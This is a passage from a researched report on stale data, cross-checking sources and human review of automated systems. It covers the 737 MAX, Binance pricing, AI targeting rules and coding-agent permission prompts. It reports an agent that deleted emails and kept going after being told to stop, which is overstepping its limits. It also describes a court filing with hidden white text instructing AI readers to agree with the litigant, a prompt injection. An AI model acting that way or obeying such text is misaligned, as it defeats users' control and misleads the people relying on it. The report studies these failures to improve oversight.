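| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 6 seconds |

The standards also limit the risk of a dangerous error without a timely alert. In a Category I approach, which can bring an aircraft to within 200 feet of the ground on instruments, that risk may be no more than 2 in 10 million.

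Six seconds is still a long time close to the ground, since an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second on a three-degree slope travels 420 metres in that time and descends about 22. But it gives the monitoring system little time to work. In North America, 38 reference stations measure the GPS signals and send their data to master stations once a second, over a network that may add at most 50 milliseconds. The master stations then send warnings by satellite in messages that last one second each. A fault that begins just after a measurement may go unmeasured for a second, so the wait, the network and the message can together take about two of the six seconds. Computing, the link to the satellite and the cockpit display have to fit into the other four. The European system allows 0.8 seconds for the display and 5.2 for everything else, according to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert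 on SBAS*, and its engineers have studied targets as short as 1.5 seconds for more demanding approaches.

GPS's past faults show which errors need such speed. Five occurred between 2008 and the writing of the Stanford chapter. In two, a satellite's clock drifted by about a metre a minute, which adds up to only 10 centimetres in six seconds. But another was a sudden jump of 20 metres, and one wrong orbit prediction led to errors of over 400 metres.

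Unlike a staleness limit, time-to-alert is measured from the moment the data become wrong, however old they are. A machine can enforce a staleness limit on its own by comparing two times, but time-to-alert requires someone to watch the source continuously. For data that change more slowly, such as the stored maps of routes and airports, *Annex 10* requires a means to update the database and to determine its effective dates.

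General guidance can be much looser. The *Data quality checklist* on the Australian government's AI website, which is for any organization that uses data in an AI system, advises users to find out how long a real event takes to show up in their data. Its example is stock levels that arrive two hours late. It also recommends checking whether old data, such as a customer's interests from 2022, are still relevant. This is sensible advice on what to measure, but it sets no limit on the age of data, so a company could follow it without ever stopping a system from acting on old data.

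No single age limit would suit both a warehouse and a hospital, so the lack of one is understandable. Aviation regulators can set limits because they know the operation, the error it can tolerate and the consequences of exceeding it. A general standard could still require each organization to record these facts for its own system, along with the limit it derives from them.

### Whether language-model agents notice stale information

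An AI agent that works for weeks accumulates notes, messages and tool results, all of which age. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested how well language models cope with this. None included the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores may understate what the best agents can now do.

In the most recent study, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user books an appointment, such as a health check or a visa interview, and returns 30 or 120 days after the appointment date to ask how to plan the evening. The record doesn't show whether the user went. The models could call a clock, and the four whose reasoning the researchers could read did so in 157 of the 168 cases where the prompt left out the current date.

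Reading the clock often did not change the advice. Of 92 answers that followed a clock reading after the appointment had passed, 42 still treated it as upcoming. The researchers also examined 346 answers and the reasoning behind them, including some where they had supplied the date or the clock reading themselves. The fact that the date had passed appeared in the reasoning for 342 of them, yet 120 of the final answers still prepared the user for the appointment.

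Putting the current date in the prompt cut the number of stale answers from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. Doing the comparison for the model helped more. When the researchers added a note with both dates and whether the appointment had passed, stale answers fell from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. However, 102 of 189 answers then contained wording associated with a completed appointment, although nobody had told the model that the appointment took place. This count is rough because it includes hedged mentions.

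Models also differed widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave stale advice in 20 of 24 cases after reading the clock, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in none of 21. The samples are small and the conversations are synthetic, but the update may have removed most of the problem for this kind of task.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between knowing and acting when new information, rather than the passage of time, makes an old fact false. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios with three questions each, and the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. In the easier scenarios, where the old and new statements concern the same thing, it recognized the outdated fact 92% of the time when asked directly. When the question assumed the old fact was still true,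 the model objected only 30% of the time. This is worrying for agents that take instructions from people or other agents, because instructions contain many assumptions.

Agents can also err by checking too much. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, asked people whether an agent should answer from what it already had or look again, given how much time had passed. They compared the choices of 18 models with people's choices in cases where people clearly agreed. The score averages how often a model looked again when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't, so guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps the best model scored just above 55%, and with them none scored above 65%. Timestamps mostly made models look again more often, whether or not people wanted them to. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or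 no effect, while extra training on such examples produced large gains in small models.

The fourth test is closer to the Amazon failure, because it involves permissions and web links that expire before the agent uses them. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) ran 38 models through 33 tasks three times each, on a simulated clock. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 77.8%. The scores also count failures where agents garble the data they pass on, so they don't measure timeliness alone. Newer versions were not always better. GPT-5 scored 70.7%, GPT-5.1 48.5% and GPT-5.2 about 75%. When GPT-5.1 retried its failures, hints about what had gone wrong helped with some garbled data but not with timing. The researchers suggest machine-readable expiry times and software that enforces waiting periods.

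The results favour leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software. A few lines of code can calculate a record's age, compare it with the limit, and either pass the result to the agent or withhold the record. Such code can't detect that someone with a broken leg can no longer cycle, because no date has passed. Chao and colleagues built a prototype for such cases that reviews old memories whenever new information arrives and marks them as current, stale, replaced or unknown. With a small model, GPT-4o-mini, the prototype raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It scored much lower on applying the change unprompted, with 32% in the easier scenarios and 43% in the harder ones.

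### Old data that are still true

One objection to strict age limits is that they throw away good data. In the example above, 68 of 1,000 seven-year-old records were wrong, so a system that refused to use any of them would lose 932 correct records to avoid 68 errors.

An expired record needs a new check, but it does not have to be deleted, because it may still be useful for other purposes. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' memories, points out that stale memories may no longer support current decisions but can still be valid as history. For example, a record of a missed appointment is no reason to prepare for tomorrow, but it still shows when the user had booked. The age limit should therefore depend on the use as well as on the record.

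How long a record can go unchecked depends heavily on its use. Suppose a check costs C, acting on a false record costs H, and a check reliably finds the error. Checking a record of age A is worthwhile once 1 − e<sup>−rA</sup>, the probability that it has become false at a rate of change r, exceeds C/H. If r is 1% a year and H is 1,000 times C, the record needs a check after 36 days. If H is only ten times C, it can wait about ten and a half years. A company can easily estimate these costs for a misdelivered parcel. Few people would accept a price for a strike on a school, so a ceiling on the probability of error makes more sense there than a ratio of costs.

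*On Age and Value of Information in Status Update Systems* (2020) cites work on measures that go beyond age, such as the "age of incorrect information" and combinations of age with quality. These measures may help designers compare systems once they know which data were wrong. They can't replace an age limit when a machine acts, because the machine can't yet identify which of its records are false.

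The Amazon outage is better evidence for the objection. AWS tracks its physical servers through leases, which work like staleness limits. A management program has to check each server's state every few minutes, and if the lease runs out, the server can't host new virtual machines. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases began to expire during the outage, although virtual machines already running were healthy. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed a new lease at once that leases timed out before the program could finish. Engineers had to slow incoming requests and restart parts of the system, and restoring all the leases took about three hours.

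A staleness limit has to be longer than the time it takes to re-check everything it covers, including after an interruption when everything has expired at once. If ten people each take six minutes per record, 1,000 records take them ten hours, so with an eight-hour limit some records would always be expired. One good feature of AWS's leases was that expiry blocked new work without affecting machines already running.

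Where someone can monitor the source, an alert may be better than an age limit. An aircraft can use GPS predictions that are many hours old because monitoring stations compare them with fresh measurements every second. The predictions stay in use while they are accurate, and the aircraft is warned within seconds if they are not. The monitoring must then be current, because a lack of alerts doesn't show that the data are good if the monitor has failed. If the monitor sends a message at regular intervals even when nothing is wrong, the receiver can treat a missing message as a fault.

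## Cross-checking: when two sources count as two

A reading from one second ago can still be wrong, and a staleness limit won't stop a machine from acting on it. To catch the error, a designer has to compare the reading with something else.

Corroboration means that a second source gives the same answer as the first. It is easy to confuse with redundancy, which means that a system has spare sources and can keep working when one breaks. In the hospital example, a backup of the chart lets the software keep working if the main server fails, but it can't corroborate the weight because it contains the same typing error. Unlike corroboration, a plausibility check needs no second source.

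Two sources corroborate each other only if their errors have different causes. Their readings should still rise and fall together, since both should follow the true value.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose software searches satellite images for missile launchers, and one site in 1,000 has one. Across 1,000 sites, a source that is right 99% of the time would report about one real launcher and ten false ones, so any one report of a launcher has only a 9% chance of being right.

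If a second source of the same quality agrees, and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance rises from 9% to 91%. Each such report multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, so the odds go from 1:999 to 99:999 and then to 9,801:999. If the second source merely copied the first, the chance stays at 9%.

Many real pairs fall in between. If a tenth of each source's errors come from a fault that misleads both, their agreement multiplies the odds by about 908 instead of 9,801, and the chance that the launcher is real drops from nine in ten to 48%.

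A system with three sources can use voting, accepting whatever at least two of them report. If each source is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. At p = 1%, this is 0.03%, about 34 times lower than the error rate of a single source.

Now suppose a tenth of the errors share a cause. One fault makes all three sources wrong 0.1% of the time (a common-cause failure), and each source is separately wrong another 0.9% of the time. The majority is then wrong about 0.1% + 3 × (0.9%)² = 0.12% of the time, only eight times better than one source. Adding two more sources would barely help, because the shared fault would keep the error rate above 0.1%. If all errors were independent, a majority of five would be wrong about 0.001% of the time.

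Both results assume that wrong sources agree with each other, which is always true for yes-or-no questions but often false for numbers. If the true altitude is 5,000 feet and two faulty altimeters read 3,000 and 7,000, there is no majority, so the system can at least detect a problem. If two independently wrong numbers match one time in a hundred, independent errors produce a false majority only about 0.0003% of the time. A shared fault is more likely to push every source to the same wrong number, so the 0.1% hardly changes. Shared causes therefore account for almost all the remaining danger in numerical data.

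Sources can also fail together without a shared fault. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a formula for this in software security. If b is the chance that a program's builder makes a certain flaw in a given case, and t is the chance that a tester misses it, then the builder makes the flaw and the tester misses it with probability E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t). The first term is the probability if the two failed independently. The second, the covariance, is positive when both find the same cases hard.

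The formula works for sensors too. Suppose two cameras are each wrong on 10% of foggy images and never on clear ones, and one image in ten is foggy. Each camera is wrong 1% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.01% of the time, but the true figure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, ten times as high.

Sensors that use different physics tend to make different errors. Sunlight reflecting off clouds might look like a rocket's exhaust to a heat-sensing satellite, but it would not return a radar echo. A missile-warning network that requires both signals is therefore less likely to report a false launch, unless both pass through one computer that can malfunction and display a launch when neither sensor has detected one.

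### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a small vane on each side of its nose to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the airplane and the oncoming air. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the angle was high, but it relied on only one vane. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (2022), erroneous data from one vane activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both airplanes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

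Before the Lion Air flight, a repair had left the airplane's replacement vane miscalibrated. The air-data unit labeled the readings valid because the vane's electrical circuit worked, regardless of whether the angle was right. The FAA calls such data "valid erroneous."

Software on the MAX could compare the two vanes, but only to alert the pilots. The alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge, and it appeared only after the vanes had differed by more than 10 degrees for over 10 seconds. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, at 0.27 degrees a second, by up to 2.5 degrees per command. If a vane failed suddenly in flight, MCAS could finish a full command in about nine seconds, before the alert came on. The pilots could counter it with a switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go.

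The redesigned software compares the two vanes' readings itself. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it turns off MCAS and the related Speed Trim function for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose.

If the vanes' readings are closer than that, the software takes the middle value of the two readings and its own previous result. Suppose the left vane reads a steady 4 degrees while the right one swings between 1 and 7. If the previous result was 4, the middle value stays at 4 and the swings have no effect. MCAS is also limited to one nose-down command for each episode of high angle, so an error that gets through does less harm.

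The software goes back to a single source only when it detects that one vane's circuit has failed. It then ignores that vane, and MCAS continues with the other. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. That is reasonable for unrelated faults, but hail that broke one vane's circuit might also bend the other vane.

The comparison also can't catch a repair shop's error if the shop miscalibrates both vanes by the same amount, because their readings would agree. Each vane has to be checked against an outside standard. The revised repair instructions add an independent final check, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required a sensor test on the existing fleet, in which a fixture holds the vane at a set position to verify its reading.

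When two vanes disagree, the comparison can't show which one is wrong. The European regulator, EASA, asked Boeing to consider adding a third. Boeing decided against it, and EASA agreed that no rule required a third vane and that fitting one would take significant engineering work, FlightGlobal reported.

Boeing instead added plausibility checks, which can settle a disagreement between two vanes by comparing each with how a vane should behave in flight. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that run these checks. At takeoff, a vane should swing briefly to a high value, then read near zero once the airplane gains speed. After a bird strike, a vane may jump to a very high value and lose the current that keeps it free of ice. When a vane fails a test, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and alerts the pilots that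 the left or right vane has failed.

Boeing's engineers looked up every vane failure in several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught them all. This is good evidence about known kinds of failure but weaker evidence about new ones, because the engineers probably designed the monitors with some of the old failures in mind.

The FAA certified the first model with the new system, the 737-10, on October 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026). The certification started two legal deadlines set out in the Federal Register (2025). After one year, the FAA may not certify a newly built MAX without the system or an equivalent, and after three years, airlines may not operate any MAX without it.

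### Two prices from one exchange

The crypto exchange Binance appeared to cross-check its prices. Its customers trade with borrowed money and pledge coins as collateral. If the collateral's value falls too far, Binance's software liquidates the position, selling the customer's holdings to repay the loan.

Binance valued BNSOL, a coin that represents a staked (locked-up) holding of another coin, SOL, by averaging two prices. According to a Binance notice (2025), BNSOL's price in USDT, a coin tied to the dollar, had a 30% weight, and BNSOL's price in SOL, multiplied by SOL's price in USDT, had a 70% weight. All these prices came from Binance's own market. If heavy selling there halved BNSOL's price against both USDT and SOL, both calculations would give half the old value, regardless of what buyers were paying elsewhere.

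Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reports that a market crash on October 10, 2025, erased a record $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions. During the crash USDe, another dollar-tied coin, fell to $0.65 on Binance but barely moved on the trading platform Curve, according to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* A customer who had pledged 1,000 USDe for an $800 loan would have had collateral worth $650 on Binance's books. Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* reports that WBETH, a staked form of the coin ether, lost 80% of its value on Binance in under two minutes, and that BNSOL also lost 80% over the next seven minutes. Forced sales on Binance also pushed down the prices that Binance used to decide on further liquidations.

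Binance denies that these coins caused the wider crash. In a statement reproduced in Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025), it says the market reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC and the coins fell severely after 21:36. This order of events supports its denial. In January, Binance added that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before its valuations went wrong (CoinDesk, 2026). But it also acknowledged that the bad valuations contributed to some liquidations, according to AMBCrypto. It paid about $283 million to customers who lost collateral this way.

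Binance had announced a fix for BNSOL and WBETH four days before the crash. It brought the change forward to October 11, the day after the crash. The new valuation uses the official rate at which holders can redeem BNSOL for SOL, so panic selling of BNSOL no longer affects it. Binance later said it had improved its use of prices from other exchanges and tightened the limits on how far its valuations can deviate.

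A redemption rate can be wrong too. In *When the Peg Breaks*, Li and Xu (2026) studied automated lending markets, many of which always value a coin tied to the dollar at $1. Suppose the coin trades at $0.50 and the market lends up to 80% of the assumed $1. Anyone can buy a coin for $0.50, pledge it, borrow $0.80 and never repay. The lenders are left with $0.50 of collateral for every $0.80 they lent, a loss of 37.5%. Li and Xu found 15 cases in three years in which lending markets kept valuing a coin above its market price, with total losses of $686.8 million. Lenders who had never held the coin bore two-thirds of those losses.

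The choice of source therefore determines who loses money when the source is wrong. If traders panic over a sound coin and the software follows the market price, borrowers lose their collateral at a bad price. If the coin has really failed and the software uses the official rate, lenders lose money. Software that compares the two could stop making new loans when they diverge and delay liquidations until someone finds out why. That would block the $0.80 trick and avoid fire sales of sound coins, but if the coin had really failed, lenders' losses on existing loans would grow during the wait.

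### A non-AI source for military targets

The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a bill that a bipartisan group introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require cross-checking for any use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system. For five years after enactment, the commander or operator would have to verify each target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence."

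Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes this as verification with "a non-AI source", but the text excludes only material that is exclusively AI-generated. An AI-written summary would therefore qualify if an analyst had added one sentence. The condition could also be read as applying only to "data", in which case any secondary source would qualify, including another AI system.

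Even a strict rule requiring a non-AI source might not have saved the school in Minab. People maintain the Pentagon's main target database largely by hand, so it would count as a non-AI source. If Maven displayed the building because of its entry in that database, a commander could have satisfied the rule by looking up the same entry and finding a military target, without consulting an independent source.

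What matters is whether the second source goes back to a different observation.

| Check on a proposed target | Can it catch a misread entry? | Can it catch a false entry? |
|---|---|---|
| A second AI model reads the same database entry | Often | No |
| An analyst reads the same database entry | Often | No |
| An AI model examines new satellite images | Often | Often |
| An analyst examines new satellite images | Often | Often |

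The analyst who rereads the entry is a non-AI source but can't detect that the entry is false. An AI model with new images could detect it, and Maven's new anomaly flags might do something similar. Congress could fix this by requiring the second source to rest on an observation the first did not use. Commanders would then need provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and what anyone did to it, because two reports that look separate can come from one old photograph.

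The bill may change or fail. Axios notes that the annual defense policy bill is the most likely vehicle for such rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate's draft of that bill has its own provisions on autonomous weapons, but it is uncertain whether Congress will pass them.

### AI that checks AI

Companies face the same problem when they use one AI system to check another. *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Elena Kvochko of Trustguard AI, who recommended at a 2026 conference that separate systems do the work and the verification because "you don't want AI to grade its own work." Separation is sensible, but separate systems can still make the same mistakes.

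Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, measured how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. They repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-interceptor program and many of the programs failed on the same inputs. In the 2026 experiment, AI coding agents wrote the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 versions that passed a screening test were then run on a million cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

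Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. Over two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the errors had been independent, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure in the million cases. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and a majority vote can't correct an error when most of the versions get the same part wrong.

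A second model bought from another company may not be independent of the first. Ghanem points out that vendors train on overlapping public data and may build on the same base models. He also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that as models become more capable, their errors become more alike. If that continues, better checkers could catch more errors overall while becoming less independent of the systems they check.

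Ghanem proposes measuring independence by planting known flaws from an unrelated source and comparing how often the checker misses those with how often it misses the first system's own flaws. If it misses 5% of the planted flaws and 20% of the first system's, the ratio is 4, and the two systems share blind spots. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Someone has to repeat the test whenever either model changes.

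Ordinary software is often a better second source than another language model. A program that checks whether a number is within limits doesn't share a language model's error patterns, though it catches only the errors its programmers anticipated. Even unrelated checkers will agree on a wrong dose if they all use the same mistyped patient weight.

### When the sources disagree

A system whose sources disagree can stop using them (as the MAX does), substitute a safe default, wait for a third source, or ask a person. Each option has a drawback. When the MAX turns off MCAS, the pilots also lose Speed Trim, even though it may have been working. EASA accepted that loss when it approved the two-sensor design.

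The burden of cross-checking depends largely on how often the sources disagree, and a weak second source disagrees often. A suggestive comparison appears in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), a critique of the House bill by a retired general and a defense-technology executive. It reports that the Army could consider a tank gunner battle-ready once the gunner correctly identified 80% of vehicles on flash cards as friend or foe, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. The critique uses the comparison to question why human action should be the safety standard.

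The gunner could still be useful as a second source. If the two judge separately and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.012 = 0.24% of vehicles, compared with 1.2% for the algorithm alone. The gunner would catch four-fifths of the algorithm's mistakes. But they would disagree on about 21% of vehicles, and the algorithm would be right in 95% of those cases. If the gunner sees the algorithm's answer first and tends to go along with it, there will be fewer delays, but the gunner will catch fewer mistakes.

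Whether a delay on one target in five is acceptable depends on the target. A strike on a fixed building can usually wait a day, but intercepting a missile can't, which is why the House bill exempts missile defense. But mistakes in missile defense can be deadly. In 2003, as the same critique recalls, American Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents and killed three crew members, partly because of identification failures. An automatic comparison with a second sensor might fit into the seconds available even where a human check does not.

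The bill would require the Pentagon to report within a year how far its procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. The Pentagon would not have to report how many of the stopped targets turned out to be wrong, so Congress would not learn how many mistakes the checks had caught.

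## Human oversight: what a reviewer needs for a check to be real

The House bill would have a commander or operator verify each target, and many other rules for fast systems also rely on a person's approval. The case against trusting that approval has two premises. The first is that a review can stop an error only if the reviewer has enough time, can get the information that would expose the error, judges independently of the machine, and has the authority to stop the action. The second is that fast systems take away at least one of these conditions. If both are true, a record of approval is weak evidence that anyone checked the action.

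The first premise can be written as a product of four probabilities. Let t be the chance that the reviewer has time for a proper check, i the chance that the available information then exposes the error, j the chance that the reviewer judges it to be an error instead of going along with the machine, and a the chance that the reviewer can act on that judgement. The review stops the error with probability t × i × j × a. If each is 90%, the product is about 66%. If the information is missing, as on the dosing screen for a new patient, i is zero and the review cannot stop the error, however much time the clinician has.

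All four conditions also have to hold for the same person. In the Minab case, the analyst who flagged the school had the information, while the commanders had the authority to wait.

One objection to the first premise is that approval can help even if the reviewer catches nothing, because people take more care when they expect to answer for a decision. Ghanem makes this point about developers who know they will have to justify a deployment. This is a good reason to name a responsible person, but even a careful person can't spot a false record that looks normal.

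The second premise is too strong. The rush at Minab came from people who wanted many targets quickly, and software that filters out routine cases can give reviewers more time for the rest. Fast systems often remove one of the four conditions, but the owner of a particular system can measure whether it does so.

### Automation bias

Researchers have run experiments on independence for decades. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

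On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes what appears to be the same experiment, which Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999.

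The aided students still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7. But on the 12 events where the aid failed, they responded correctly about 47% of the time, compared with about 99% for the unaided students. The second comparison matters more for oversight, because a reviewer's job is to catch the machine's errors. Lack of time doesn't explain the result, since a gauge stayed in its red zone for ten seconds and nearly all the unaided students noticed.

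In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the machine had not flagged and to follow wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing unflagged events. A second reviewer may therefore add little if both reviewers look at the same screen after the machine has given its answer.

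Experience with AI also affects how much people rely on it, though not linearly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. A short course could therefore leave a reviewer in the group most prone to over-reliance. This is a guess, because the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

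Military training might reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a sample from the US Military Academy less prone to it than the general public. But the paper notes that organizational decisions at senior levels can cause harm even when the operator doesn't have this bias. Minab may be an example, since commanders there reportedly disregarded the software's warnings.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

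Coding agents provide newer evidence because many ask a person before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That figure proves little by itself, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands were bad.

To measure what reviewers miss, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

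The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain could be larger if people were less tired because they reviewed only the few requests that the classifier flagged as uncertain.

Anthropic used this result to justify making automatic review the default in its own product. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and developers may take more care with their own work, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives little reason to expect that they always do. It examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let agents act without asking them.

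Approval habits are also hard to interpret. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, which warns designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the cause may be fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have switched from reading each request to watching the work, which would be sensible if they notice problems in time.

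### What the reviewer can see

Even an alert reviewer needs the right information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in the products it surveyed show a raw command on a single line. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Like the clinician who sees 154 kilograms and correct arithmetic, the user doesn't have the information needed to catch a problem.

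Reviewers may also run the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because their generic checks could not reveal them. Similarly, confirming that every field in a target record is filled in does not show whether the building is still a barracks.

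Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, describes a litigant who hid white text on a white background in a court filing, telling any AI system that read it to agree with him. A person and an AI system could therefore get different information from the same file. In another case, a lawyer said he had removed false citations from an AI-written draft, but the uncorrected draft was filed anyway. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version.

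If a target record changes after an officer approves it, the approval should lapse until someone looks at the new record. The reviewer's screen should also show when each important fact was last observed, where it came from, and whether an independent source agrees. Without those details, the reviewer has to either trust the record or investigate it, and there may be no time to investigate.

### Measuring whether review works

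Ghanem proposes seven conditions for effective review and ways to measure each. The values in the last column are invented examples of bad results.

| Condition | Indicator | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted faults the reviewer catches without the machine's help | 40% |
| Time | Median review time compared with the decision window; length of the queue | A 50-second review in a 30-second window |
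| Information | Audit of decision records for missing fields | A third lack an observation date |
| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions where the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's; how often the two disagree | They never disagree |
| Vigilance | Share of planted faults caught over time; override rate compared with the machine's known error rate | The machine errs in 2% of cases and the reviewer overrides 0.1% |
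| Organizational independence | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest | The reviewer reports to the team that built the system |
| Authority to halt | Time needed to stop the system in drills | Four minutes, when harm takes one |

The time indicator alone can't detect reviewers who approve cases without checking them. A reviewer who approves everything after one second has a median review time far below any decision window, and so appears to have plenty of time. An auditor also needs to know how long a proper check takes, and can measure this by giving competent reviewers a sample of cases without a deadline. If a proper check takes four minutes, reviewers with a one-second median aren't doing one.

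The override rate can only set an upper limit on how many errors reviewers catch. If a machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions and the reviewer overrides three decisions, the reviewer caught at most 15% of the errors. If the reviewer overrides 20, they could have caught every error, or they could have caught none and overridden 20 correct decisions.

Planted faults measure the catch rate directly, but an auditor needs enough of them. A reviewer who misses one fault in ten still has a 4% chance (0.9<sup>30</sup>) of catching 30 in a row. The auditor also needs different kinds of faults, because a hospital tested only on wrong arithmetic could get an excellent score and still never notice a mistyped weight. Some planted faults should be false records on a normal-looking screen, which a reviewer can expose only by checking the patient or another source. Anthropic showed how to do this safely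 by changing only the text that testers saw, so that no dangerous command could run.

Recording a judgement first is the condition that most directly addresses what went wrong in Skitka's experiment. A clinician who writes "about 70 kilograms" before opening the dosing screen will probably notice a figure of 154. But this takes time, because the person has to do part of the machine's job. At high volumes, an organization might do it only for its most dangerous decisions and a random sample of the others.

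Ghanem did not test these indicators experimentally, and acceptable values will differ between fields. The indicators are still more informative than a record that somebody clicked "approve". An owner who knows the catch rate can decide whether to hire reviewers, redesign the screen or stop counting the review as a safeguard.

### What existing rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to Li and colleagues, the oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Ghanem adds that overseers must be able to intervene or halt the system, and to remain aware of automation bias.

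Awareness is weak protection, though. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid was fallible. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still missed events that it did not announce. Article 14 is stronger on authority, since a reviewer who can halt the system has real power if the halt works. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails and did not stop when told to.

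The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls more loosely for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This lets commanders apply different standards to a missile interceptor and a planned strike, which is reasonable because the time available to decide is so different. But the phrase alone doesn't specify how many seconds an operator needs for a decision or what the screen must show, so an inspector would have trouble proving that a particular approval fell short.

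The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, gives more specific advice in *Human review*. Reviewers should have a manageable caseload and enough time, and they should be qualified, independent and able to influence senior decisions. The guidance also advises organizations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. It suggests an optional test called "mystery shopping", similar to Ghanem's planted faults, in which an organization gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check whether their input is meaningful.

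The guidance does not define a manageable caseload, but an auditor can compare the caseload with the time a proper check takes. More seriously, none of the provisions described here, in any of the three sets of rules, requires the reviewer to check a source outside the system. A reviewer with time, training and a stop button could comply by studying only the system's output, and would still approve the wrong dose.

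### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green raised a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his claim that such policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people "are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making." Green argues that human oversight can appear to satisfy legal principles without improving decisions. Agencies then adopt flawed algorithms that they might otherwise have had to reject, and avoid responsibility for the harm.

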